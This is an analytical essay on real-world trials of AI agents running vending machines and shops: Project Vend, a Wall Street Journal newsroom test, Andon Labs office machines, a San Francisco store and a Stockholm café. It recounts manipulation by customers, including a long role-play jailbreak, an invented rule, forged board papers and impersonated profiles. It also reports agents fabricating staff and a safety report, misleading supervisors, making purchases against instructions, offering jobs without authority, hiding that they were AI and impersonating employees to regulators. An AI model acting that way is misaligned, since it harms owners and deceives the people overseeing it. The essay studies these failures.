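The trial hardly tested whether the agent would look after somebody else's money. The prompt described the agent as the owner, and the published part mentions no investor or employer it had to answer to, so it had little reason to think the money was anyone else's. Giving away a tungsten cube was therefore bad business, but not the breach of trust it would have been for a manager giving away an owner's stock. The agent still failed to follow its instructions, which were to make a profit.

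The money wasn't the agent's, though Anthropic didn't report whose it was. The shop was Anthropic's project, so the company presumably bore the loss, and the discounted cubes went to its own staff. Two hundred dollars is not much for a company to pay for a month of office entertainment and widely read research, and a manager who knew all this might reasonably have let the discounts stand.

The agent could have asked Andon Labs, at no charge, whether employees should get a discount. A careful manager would have asked in the first week, but Anthropic reports no occasion on which the agent did. Not asking is probably a better ground for criticism than the discounts, because the criticism holds whoever the owner was. A cleaner test of fidelity would name the owner in the prompt, state what the owner wants, and use customers who don't work for the same firm.

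### One shop, one month

Nobody ran the same shop with a human in charge. Free drinks beside the fridge probably made it hard for anyone to earn much from snacks, so M, a good shopkeeper's profit, may have been small, but it was probably not negative. The only charge in the published prompt is the hourly fee for physical work, so a shopkeeper who bought and sold nothing would have finished with about $1,000, more than the agent did.

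Petersson told PYMNTS that the real shop did worse than the simulation mainly because human customers could interact with the agent. The agent's discounts support this explanation, but the comparison is loose because the simulated results PYMNTS cites come from other models. The shop also ran only once, and a second month in the same lunchroom might have gone quite differently if nobody had asked for tungsten. Without the one-day loss on tungsten, the shop would have ended near $900, still a loss but a fairly ordinary one for a new business.

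The customers were also unusual, and Petersson calls them a very narrow distribution of people. The trial doesn't show how much the agent would have given away to customers who weren't trying to get money out of it.

Anthropic built the model, hosted the shop, employed the customers and wrote the report. This gave it a reason to play down failures, but it described them bluntly and wrote that it "would not hire Claudius". The lack of counts is a bigger problem. Anthropic reports "numerous" discount codes and "many" lowered quotes without saying how many customers asked, so readers can't tell whether the agent gave in to one request in ten or nine in ten. TIME, CBS News and Lewis-Kraus add good anecdotes, but much of what they report also comes from people at Anthropic.

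The company still thought that better prompts, better business tools and more capable models would fix most of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". That forecast has since gained some support. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Petersson doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better than the agents did.

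## Project Vend, second phase: newer models, better tools and an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the shop open after its bad first month and rebuilt most of it while it was running. The agent, still called Claudius, named the business "Vendings and Stuff". By December 18, 2025, when Anthropic reported the results, Claudius was running on a newer model, working with two other agents and selling in three cities. Almost no weeks were ending in a loss.

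### New models, tools and rules

The shop moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it better tools, many of which addressed failures from the first month. Anthropic didn't train either new model to run a shop or add new defences against manipulation.

The agent got access to purchase costs, a web browser, payment links and a records system for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The records system made it less dependent on its own notes. The agent could also set itself reminders and send out feedback forms, but a human still had to make every purchase.

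Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check a new product's price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Some customers noticed the higher prices. In one of the Slack messages that Logan Graham showed CBS News in November 2025, an employee asked why 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy candy, had cost $15, or about $57 a pound.

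Andon Labs also changed how the agent handled many customers at once. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent gave poor service when ten Slack threads were open, because it had to jump between unrelated orders. In the new version, several branches of the same agent run in parallel, each handling one thread. They share some memory, so customers still seem to be dealing with one shopkeeper. The risk is that a branch may lack information about what another has promised.

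Employees ordered so much custom merchandise that the shop got a separate agent for it, named Clothius, which could order T-shirts, hats and socks with a picture on them. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* gives margins read from Anthropic's charts: above 40% for the stress balls, and a 50% loss for hats with the shop's name on them. If that loss is a share of the selling price, a hat that cost the shop $15 would have sold for about $10. Anthropic isn't sure why the hats were so cheap.

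Clothius even made money on some of the tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the cubes' margin accounts for the cost of the machine. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked well partly because the roles were clearly separate, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. The products probably helped too, because employees had few other places to get items like custom stress balls, whereas they could get a free Coke Zero from the fridge next to the original shop.

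### Three cities and fewer bad weeks

Employees elsewhere felt left out, so the shop expanded to New York and London and got a second machine in San Francisco. Anthropic jokes that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on its most popular items. The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results from March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and no losing week from October onwards. Anthropic is slightly more cautious, saying that losing weeks were "largely eliminated" as the phase went on.

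The chart combines all the locations, so it could hide a loss at one machine. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figure accounts for model fees or for the time of the people who bought the goods and filled the shelves. When CBS News asked Graham in November how the business was doing, he laughed and said it had lost quite a bit of money. His answer is consistent with a run of good weeks in the autumn if they had not yet made up for losses in the spring, or if he was mainly thinking of the early days.

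### Seymour Cash

The most ambitious addition was a manager. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius wasn't prioritizing the finances, so Andon Labs set up a second agent, a CEO named Seymour Cash, to monitor Claudius and prompted it strongly to put profit first. Seymour Cash could set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it on a shared Slack channel. According to Graham in the CBS News report, the two agents negotiated until they agreed on a price to offer the employee.

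In one message that Anthropic prints, Seymour Cash congratulates Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and sets out a target of $15,000 for the third quarter. It requires its own approval for all financial decisions and forbids any margin below 50%, which means that the shop must charge at least twice what an item costs. It gives revenue so far as $2,649.20, correctly works this out as 17.7% of the target, and then states that $12,287.25 remains. The right figure is

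$15,000 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80

so the manager was $63.55 out. The slip did no harm in a pep talk, but this was the agent that had to approve every refund and discount. An owner would be wise to leave its sums to a spreadsheet.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. Seymour Cash also turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer. However, it approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them, which gives an approval rate of

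8 ÷ (8 + 1) ≈ 89%

More than 100 refusals therefore imply more than 800 approvals.

On Latent Space, Backlund described how Seymour Cash came to approve exceptions. It would begin by defending the margin, Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Seymour Cash would then agree to make an exception. Claudius had in effect become the customer's advocate, and the longer the two agents talked, the more they agreed. This account suggests that Seymour Cash was too lenient. Its high approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because a manager should grant most requests if the staff ask only for sensible exceptions.

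Petersson's explanation is that both agents are helpful assistants underneath, regardless of their prompts, and that they revert to behaving that way as their context fills up with each other's messages over a few hours of conversation. Anthropic points out that the two ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. Both explanations could be right. Using another developer's model as the manager would have been a simple way to test the second.

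It is also unclear why discounts fell so much when the manager refused only one request in nine. Claudius may have stopped offering discounts it would have had to justify, which would be a benefit of having even a lenient manager. Or customers may have asked for fewer.

Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The extra refunds could outweigh the savings from fewer discounts, because a refund returns the full price rather than part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop used to grant 100 discounts of $2 each and 20 refunds a month. Cutting the discounts by 80% would save $160, but tripling the refunds would add 40 more, so the owner would be worse off if the average refund were above $4. It could easily be higher than that in a shop that sells custom clothing and metal cubes.

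Some of those refunds may have been owed, because an order was late or wrong, for instance. The shop was also growing, and more sales normally bring more refunds. Anthropic reports changes in the number of refunds, not in refunds per sale, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from generosity. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite its AI CEO.

Some mornings, the people running the shop found that the two agents had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Seymour Cash announced "eternal transcendence" and said that 12 hours and 47 minutes of work had taken the business from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents, although the machines were on only two. Claudius agreed enthusiastically and mentioned 27 notes recording the journey. Petersson told Latent Space that when Andon Labs sorted the agents' messages by topic, one cluster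 was about religion and transcendence. Anthropic compares these exchanges to the "spiritual bliss" it described in its Claude 4 system card.

Backlund mostly found the overnight chats annoying because the tokens cost money. The AI manager should have stopped the conversations, but it was one of the two agents talking. More forceful prompting eventually fixed the problem.

### Onions, a security guard and gold bars

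The agents had become much better at ordinary sales, but employees could still talk them into unusual deals. A product engineer asked Claudius whether the shop would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Neither agent saw a problem. In a message published by Anthropic, Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

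So the deal would have been a bet on the price of onions, with no onions sold. Seymour Cash had set the price at $0.65 a pound, the middle of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. At $0.80 the shop would have owed $60 (400 pounds × $0.15), and at $0.50 it would have received $60. The shop charged no fee, so by Seymour Cash's own estimate it could expect to earn nothing for taking the risk. Then another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind. Seymour Cash apologised and cancelled the deal.

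When a member of the company's education team reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying, Claudius first asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage of $16.50 at the time, and the agent had no authority to employ anyone. When another employee objected, Claudius dropped the idea and said that it would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

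The people running the trial asked Claudius to hold a vote on a name for the new CEO. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected CEO. Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash.

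Petersson remembers the vote a little differently. In the Latent Space interview, he says one employee claimed that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had pledged the votes of all its staff, which gave a suggested name 164,000 votes. Another persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who would be CEO, got friends to support him and resigned the next day. The accounts agree that Claudius accepted a human as its boss because of a vote it had misunderstood. This mattered because every financial decision was supposed to need the CEO's approval, so someone who wanted to exploit the title could have approved his own discounts.

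Employees also tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them succeeded. Underpricing gold is worse than underpricing tungsten, because the buyer can resell it immediately and come back for more. If the shop paid $4,000 for an ounce and sold it at 5% below cost, it would lose $200, about as much as the first shop lost in its whole month.

The human who approved purchases would probably have stopped a sale like that. But the onion contract, the job offer and the election didn't start with a purchase, so that approval step would have done little to prevent them. The shop apparently lost no money on them because Anthropic's staff noticed each problem and stepped in.

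### Too many changes at once

The trial doesn't show which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools, the prompts and the other agents over the same few months, and the customers changed as well. The table sorts the changes by which term each probably affected in the formula P = M − C − Y, where M is a good shopkeeper's profit, C is the loss from inability and Y is the loss from yielding.

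| Change | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| Newer models | C and Y |
| Customer records, visible costs, browser, payment links and compulsory checks | Mainly C |
| The manager and stricter prompts | Mainly Y |
| Custom merchandise and new locations | Mainly M |
| Customers tiring of asking for deals | Y, with no change in the agent |

The last row poses the biggest problem for measuring fidelity. Anthropic says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. For example, if requests fell from 100 a week to 20 and the agent kept granting half of them, discounts would fall from 50 to 10. That 80% drop would match the one that followed the manager's arrival, even though the agent was as easy to persuade as before. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how many people asked as well as how many succeeded.

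The timing doesn't show which change led to the profitable weeks either. They began just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, which suggests the model was the cause, but the company doesn't say when the shop started using it. The AI manager was probably in place before the losses stopped, since it was already setting targets for the third quarter, and Anthropic was also adding machines and products.

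Anthropic says the compulsory checks mattered a lot, which is believable because the first agent's worst habit was quoting a price before it knew the cost. The trial doesn't support The Decoder's stronger conclusion that structure mattered more to profits than the model's intelligence did, because nobody ran Sonnet 3.7 with the new checks in the same shop, or Sonnet 4.5 without them. A weaker model might have ignored the procedures or carried them out badly.

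Anthropic could have separated some of the causes fairly easily by switching the AI manager off every other week for two months, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the concessions made with and without it. This would have made the experiment more informative, but it might have hurt the business, which the company was openly trying to improve. Anthropic describes the project as a free-form experiment.

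### The shop in 2026

Later reports from the shop are good but include no figures. Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that six months after the shop opened, the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". If he was counting from March 2025, that fits the chart, where steady profits begin in October. It also fits the slowdown in attacks by Anthropic's staff, which had led the company to take the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The shop probably became boring both because the agent had improved and because its customers had stopped trying to break it.

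Backlund said in the 2026 interview with Latent Space that the shop was running on the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it had less need of a strict boss. He said Seymour Cash took on new projects, such as a proposed mystery box, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests. This is closer to the arrangement that had worked with Clothius, in which each agent had its own job.

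The agents could also buy things from Amazon themselves using a web browser, whereas in December 2025 a human still had to make the purchases. Backlund doesn't say whether anyone now approves orders before they go through. This matters to an owner because the check on purchases had been the main thing preventing bad promises from causing losses.

The agents still had trouble coordinating. A few weeks before the interview, they were discussing who should buy an item when Seymour Cash told Claudius not to. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message in time. It finished the order and reported the purchase directly below the instruction. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed, and that they would have to talk about its job. If Seymour Cash had started its own checkout first, the owner might have paid for the item twice.

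## The Wall Street Journal trial: customers who tried to break the shop

By autumn 2025 Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick the shop, so the company looked for people who would. In mid-November it invited the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to be the first outsiders to try the agent. Joanna Stern, then the paper's technology columnist, agreed, and Stern's colleagues spent three weeks trying to get things for free. Anthropic describes the newsroom as an adversarial environment that it didn't control.

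### The cabinet and the spending rules

Andon Labs built the shop and its software. Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to its side, a touch-screen kiosk and a makeshift security camera on top. Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock. The agent had the same job as in Anthropic's office.

The agent started with $1,000, according to Wilkins in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. At first a person had to approve each purchase, but later the agent could place orders of up to $80 on its own.

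The cabinet had no lock, so anyone could have taken a bag of chips without paying. Journalists still spent hours talking the agent into dropping its prices, probably because they cared more about beating it than about the food.

Anthropic wanted the journalists to test the setups from both phases of its office shop. The trial began with Claude Sonnet 3.7 working alone. After a week, Sonnet 4.5 took over, with Seymour Cash as its manager.

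### How Sonnet 3.7 came to give everything away

The agent was strict while only a few people were in the Slack channel. Wilkins reports that it told one journalist it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 colleagues.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was selling snacks in a university basement in Soviet Moscow in 1962. The agent eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", an economic experiment in which everything in the machine would be free from noon to 2 p.m. that Monday.

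The offer was supposed to end, but Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, made it permanent. Barry told the agent that it had broken a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Barry had made the rule up. Even a real rule about privacy would have had nothing to do with the price of soda, but the agent set every price to zero. (In Wilkins's version the invented rule banned charging for goods. Stern was there, so the account in To Vima is probably the better one.)

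Most of the customers in Anthropic's lunchroom had asked for favours, but Barry gave an order in the name of the organisation that housed the machine. A shop inside an office has to follow the office's rules, so an agent shouldn't ignore every complaint about compliance. This agent's mistake was to accept the rule without evidence and then let the person reporting the breach choose the penalty.

Around the same time, the agent agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live betta fish and some bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. It gave them all away as soon as they arrived. It also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear. In Anthropic's office, the same model had refused requests for drugs and medieval weapons, so its caution about dangerous goods was evidently limited. It was also still making things up. It told a journalist that it had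 left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for it.

### The forged board papers

When the newer version took over, Seymour Cash ended the free promotion and announced that it would wait for sales. Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special orders. This worked for a while, though Stern doesn't say how long.

Long then returned with documents. A PDF purported to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation, which pursues a stated mission as well as profit, and that its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. Fake minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the documents, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Stern thought the document was obviously AI-generated.

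Claudius passed the news to Seymour Cash, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour Cash gave in, making everything free again. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* states that both agents accepted the resolution without question, but Wilkins writes that Seymour Cash resisted a little, and Stern also describes some turmoil before it yielded. Seymour Cash probably did resist, though it is only known to have consulted Claudius, which had brought it the forgery. Stern does not mention either agent asking Andon Labs, which had set up the business, whether the shop had a board.

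Seymour Cash was there to say no, so Long targeted its authority to refuse. The forged papers removed that authority and changed what the owner supposedly wanted. An agent that believed them would have given away snacks out of loyalty. A prompt telling it to care more about its owner would not have helped, because it was wrong about who the owner was. In the formula P = M − C − Y, this loss falls somewhere between C (inability) and Y (yielding), since the agent yielded only because it could not tell a real instruction from a forged one. Claudius had made much the same mistake at Anthropic when it accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted.

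Later experiments suggest that models are better at rejecting a bare claim of authority than one with apparent support. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) found that five models all rejected a user's claim to be their developer, but three of them (not Claude or ChatGPT) accepted it after the user answered a quiz the models had written. The setting also matters. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refused an impostor using its owner's display name in one channel, then obeyed the same impostor in a new private channel and wiped its own memory files.

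Newer Claude models may be harder to fool. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models never acted on an explicit false claim of authority in more than 2,400 trials under standard conditions, though it also describes a way to get around this resistance. Most of its tests used a fixed message planted in the model's memory, whereas Long had hours to spare, could see how the agent responded, and came back with better evidence when the first trick stopped working.

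### How much the shop lost

The Journal's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, while Stern writes that the agent was more than $1,000 "in the red" by the end of its first week. The PlayStation probably accounts for most of the difference, since the Journal returned it and a new one cost roughly $500 at the time.

Suppose the shop had lost $1,050 in all when Stern wrote that figure down (the exact number is invented). Its $1,000 would have been gone and its balance would have been −$50, which fits Stern's joke that the business was bankrupt. A refund for the console would then leave a loss of

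$1,050 − $500 = $550

which fits the headline. Wilkins instead describes the agent as about $1,000 in debt. If that were literally true, the shop would have lost its starting money as well, about $2,000 in all, and even after the refund the loss would be around $1,500. The smaller figure is more likely because it agrees with both the headline and the text.

Neither figure covers the whole trial. Stern's $1,000 dates from before the newer version took over, although Wilkins and The Decoder both present it as the result after three weeks. The second round of free snacks presumably added to the loss, and any sales Seymour Cash made before then would have reduced it.

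The PlayStation also cost far more than the $80 the agent could spend without approval. That limit may not have existed yet, because the agent bought the console during the first week, and Wilkins writes that a person had to approve every purchase before the agent got its $80 allowance. Even under the later rule, a person presumably still had to approve anything above $80. So unless the controls failed, someone approved the purchase, but neither Stern nor Wilkins says who.

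That person may have thought a PlayStation would make the experiment more interesting, but an owner protecting $500 would have refused. Roughly half of the first week's loss therefore depended on a human's decision as well as the agent's.

The rest would have been much harder to stop that way. Setting a price to zero isn't a purchase, so it needed no approval and didn't count towards any spending limit. On the smaller estimate, the remaining $500 or so is about $7 for each of the 70 journalists.

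### A disaster or a list of repairs

Stern called the trial a complete disaster. Anthropic's Logan Graham called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen and regarded each failure as something to fix. He said that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress.

Stern's judgment of the business is hard to dispute. Graham's claim of progress has some support, because the newer version faced customers who had already had a week of practice, and it gave in only after seeing forged company documents, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had given in to a made-up rule. But each version ran only once, and both ended up giving everything away. The newer version could also have done better at first because of Seymour Cash, the fresh start, or a lull while the journalists thought of new tricks.

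Graham added that the model in the shop had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. This might help explain the offers of stun guns. It is a weaker excuse for the free snacks, because the guardrails on a public chatbot mainly exist to block dangerous or abusive requests, and a request for free chips is neither. Anthropic blames many of the agent's mistakes on its training to be helpful, and the company's public models receive that kind of training too. (Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent's context window had filled up.)

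Ploum (2025), in *Prepare for That Stupid World*, rejects the trial as advertising for both companies. Ploum, a writer and engineer, points out that vending machines have worked without AI for nearly a century, and that this one still needed a person to fill it. That is a good argument against buying an AI vending machine, but it matters less for a trial meant to find out how an agent behaves under pressure from customers. Ploum is right that both companies had something to gain, since Anthropic proposed the trial and the Journal got a very popular kind of story from it. They had reasons to make the failures sound funny or fixable, but no reason to invent them.

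The losses are classified more seriously in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), lists them as direct economic harm from an AI system. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. The classification also seems too severe for a loss that Anthropic had more or less invited.

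### Hostile customers and ordinary trade

The newsroom trial provides very little evidence of how much an agent would lose to ordinary customers, because it had hardly any. Its customers were journalists, for whom paying full price would have been less fun than trying to trick the agent. In *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), a Semafor podcast interview, a host described Stern's video about the trial as an attempt to jailbreak the machine and as the sort of stunt she does. Asked what would come next, Stern replied, "Still stunts."

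Anthropic's offices, which used much the same setup as the newsroom's second version, provide a rough comparison. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss became rare there as the second phase went on. The newsroom differed in several ways, including its spending rules, but the most obvious reason for the different results is that the journalists, unlike Anthropic's staff, had only just started trying to trick the agent.

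Still, a shop doesn't need many hostile customers to get into trouble. Long and Barry won free goods for the entire newsroom because the agent changed its prices for everyone. That is much worse for an owner than a concession to one customer. RetailWire describes a concession of that kind at Andon Market, a San Francisco street shop, where a customer talked the agent into giving him or her a free sweatshirt in exchange for a YouTube video. Suppose a shop serves 200 people a day and one customer in 1,000 is as persistent as Long (both numbers are invented). Such a customer would turn up about every five days, and each success could cost the shop a full day's takings.

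Ordinary customers would also have more to lose than the journalists, who risked nothing and whose office had more or less invited them to try. Forging board papers to get free goods from a real business could be fraud, and the customer might end up in court. Fear of punishment would probably deter most people who wanted a snack, and few of them would send 140 messages to save $2 anyway. It would be less likely to deter someone who wanted a $500 console, or the gold bars that Anthropic's staff had tried to buy below the market price.

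## Trials beyond Project Vend: more machines, a street shop and a café

Andon Labs was already running vending machines in several offices before the Journal's newsroom tried one. Its *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines at AI companies and firms close to the industry, run by agents on six different models. More than 500 people used the machines, and sales came to over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. The report overlaps with Project Vend, since some of the agents worked for "Vendings and Stuff", the name of Anthropic's office shop.

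### Seven office machines

Andon Labs' staff read almost every exchange between the agents and their customers. They couldn't read all the reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents, so they had other language models check those. One set of models checked short, overlapping stretches of the record as it came in and flagged obvious problems. These models often couldn't determine whether an agent's statement was true, because the evidence lay outside the stretch they were given, so the staff occasionally gave a reasoning model much longer stretches. Andon Labs also monitored each agent's private notes, which the agent had been told nobody else could see.

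The biggest loss on paper involved Claude Sonnet 4. An agent running on it announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold store credit at $1 for every $50. One customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself. The customer had paid nothing and held

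$50,000 − $1,000 = $49,000

in claims on the shop. When somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was viable, the agent estimated that it had promised goods costing $493,345 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders. Even then, it counted the customer's $1,000 as a cash injection.

Other agents made things up. Lukas Petersson asked one running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure its prices were fair. The agent described a pricing team, and when Petersson asked for names, it invented four. He also asked for the latest safety inspection report. No report existed, but the agent supplied a link and a summary that reported no fire hazards. An agent running on GPT-5 told Axel Backlund that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. It had no such tool, but it kept insisting that it did, even after Backlund threatened to shut it down.

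Andon Labs found that in practically all the deception, the agent invented something to please whoever was asking. In Vending-Bench, later models lied to suppliers for money, which went to the owner. The lies told by the agents running the office machines brought the owner nothing, and a fake safety report could have caused the owner legal trouble. GPT-5 also misled the people who were supposed to supervise it.

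Some customers copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got one, because a person still had to complete each purchase. The scaffolding was partly at fault because it let the agents see only a user's name, but the agent should have questioned the $5 price no matter who was asking.

An AI manager, also running on Claude Sonnet 4, needed Andon Labs' staff to handle some refunds. When they hadn't replied after half an hour, it wrote in capital letters in its reasoning about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created a string of useless notes and tasks. The report found no agent that resisted being shut down or tried to collect sensitive information about customers.

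Five of the report's eight examples involve Claude Sonnet 4, two involve gpt-oss-20b and one involves GPT-5. Readers can't use these counts to rank the models, because Andon Labs doesn't say how long each one ran or how many customers it dealt with.

### A street shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market to the public in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. It gave the agent, Luna, the three-year lease, $100,000, a corporate card and the goal of making a profit. According to dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000*, Petersson said that Luna had no instructions about how to design the store. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna handled stock, prices and hiring, set the opening hours and commissioned a mural. The store sells books, candles, prints and games.

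*On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna from the shop's first two weeks, lists orders for tinned seafood, deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule among the decisions that no human approved. When the checkout tool broke, Luna turned to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and an SFGATE reporter later concluded that humans still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. But the early orders suggest that nobody was checking purchases very closely. KTVU mentions large unnecessary orders and trouble with staff schedules, and a Bloomberg Law story is titled *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also failed to tell some job applicants that it was an AI.

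Luna was bad at some ordinary parts of shopkeeping. Its plan was to have no price tags, so customers would have to ask it for each price over a telephone on the counter. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the staff overruled it and labelled the goods. Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, although the label underneath showed $25. It also hadn't managed to get permits for the awning and the shop sign.

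By September, after about four months of trading, the shop had sold 800 items for around $25,000 and had just under $62,000 left, Schäfer reports. The fees for running the AI model came to about $26,000, which is

$26,000 ÷ 800 = $32.50

for each item sold, while the average item sold for $31.25. The shop would have lost money even if the goods, the premises and the staff had been free. At that rate the fees would reach $78,000 a year, which is probably not far from what a human would earn for managing a small shop in San Francisco.

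The owner's loss is probably larger than the $38,000 fall in the balance. If the $25,000 of sales went back into the budget, the shop spent $63,000, including $37,000 on things other than the model. Two full-time workers on the city's minimum wage of roughly $19 an hour would cost about $26,000 over four months. The other $11,000 could hardly cover rent, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs presumably pays some of these costs separately.

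Luna's handling of one employee also cost the shop sales. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training until Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out.

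*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that Luna had approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew the approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. As a replacement, Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview.

Forgetting the policy was a failure of ability, but Luna was evidently tracking the lateness, since it kept issuing warnings. Some of the delay therefore looks like giving in, in this case to a member of staff. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Barmann felt that the humans had led Luna to its decision. That criticism is fair, because asking whether someone with that record is still a good fit more or less suggests the answer, and these models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

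The shop was still open in late 2026. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, shows Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. The screen also shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. This could be the cash left, which would mean the shop had spent nearly three quarters of its budget, or total sales, which would mean it had sold very little since September.

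### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

Mona handled much of the setup well. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), it read the lease and listed urgent tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit. It arranged electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also designed the menu (Euronews, 2026). Mona began its job advertisement by stating that an AI was doing the hiring, and about 30 people responded. It chose people who could make coffee over applicants with PhDs.

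It also found unusual sources of income. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that strangers could redeem for free coffee, or about $3.17 a cup, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks. The headline's claim that business "boomed" refers to revenue; the café was losing money.

Mona managed the café's supplies poorly. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. According to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000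 gloves. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy groceries at higher prices. On some days the café had no bread for sandwiches.

Some of Mona's mistakes affected people outside the café. It applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. It also emailed suppliers with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to undo its orders. Willison, a software developer, argues that it's unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to an experiment, and that a human should approve messages to them. More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Nobody had pushed it to do this. It was presumably trying to get the café's paperwork done, but it put its owner at legal risk, much as the price-fixing agents did in simulation.

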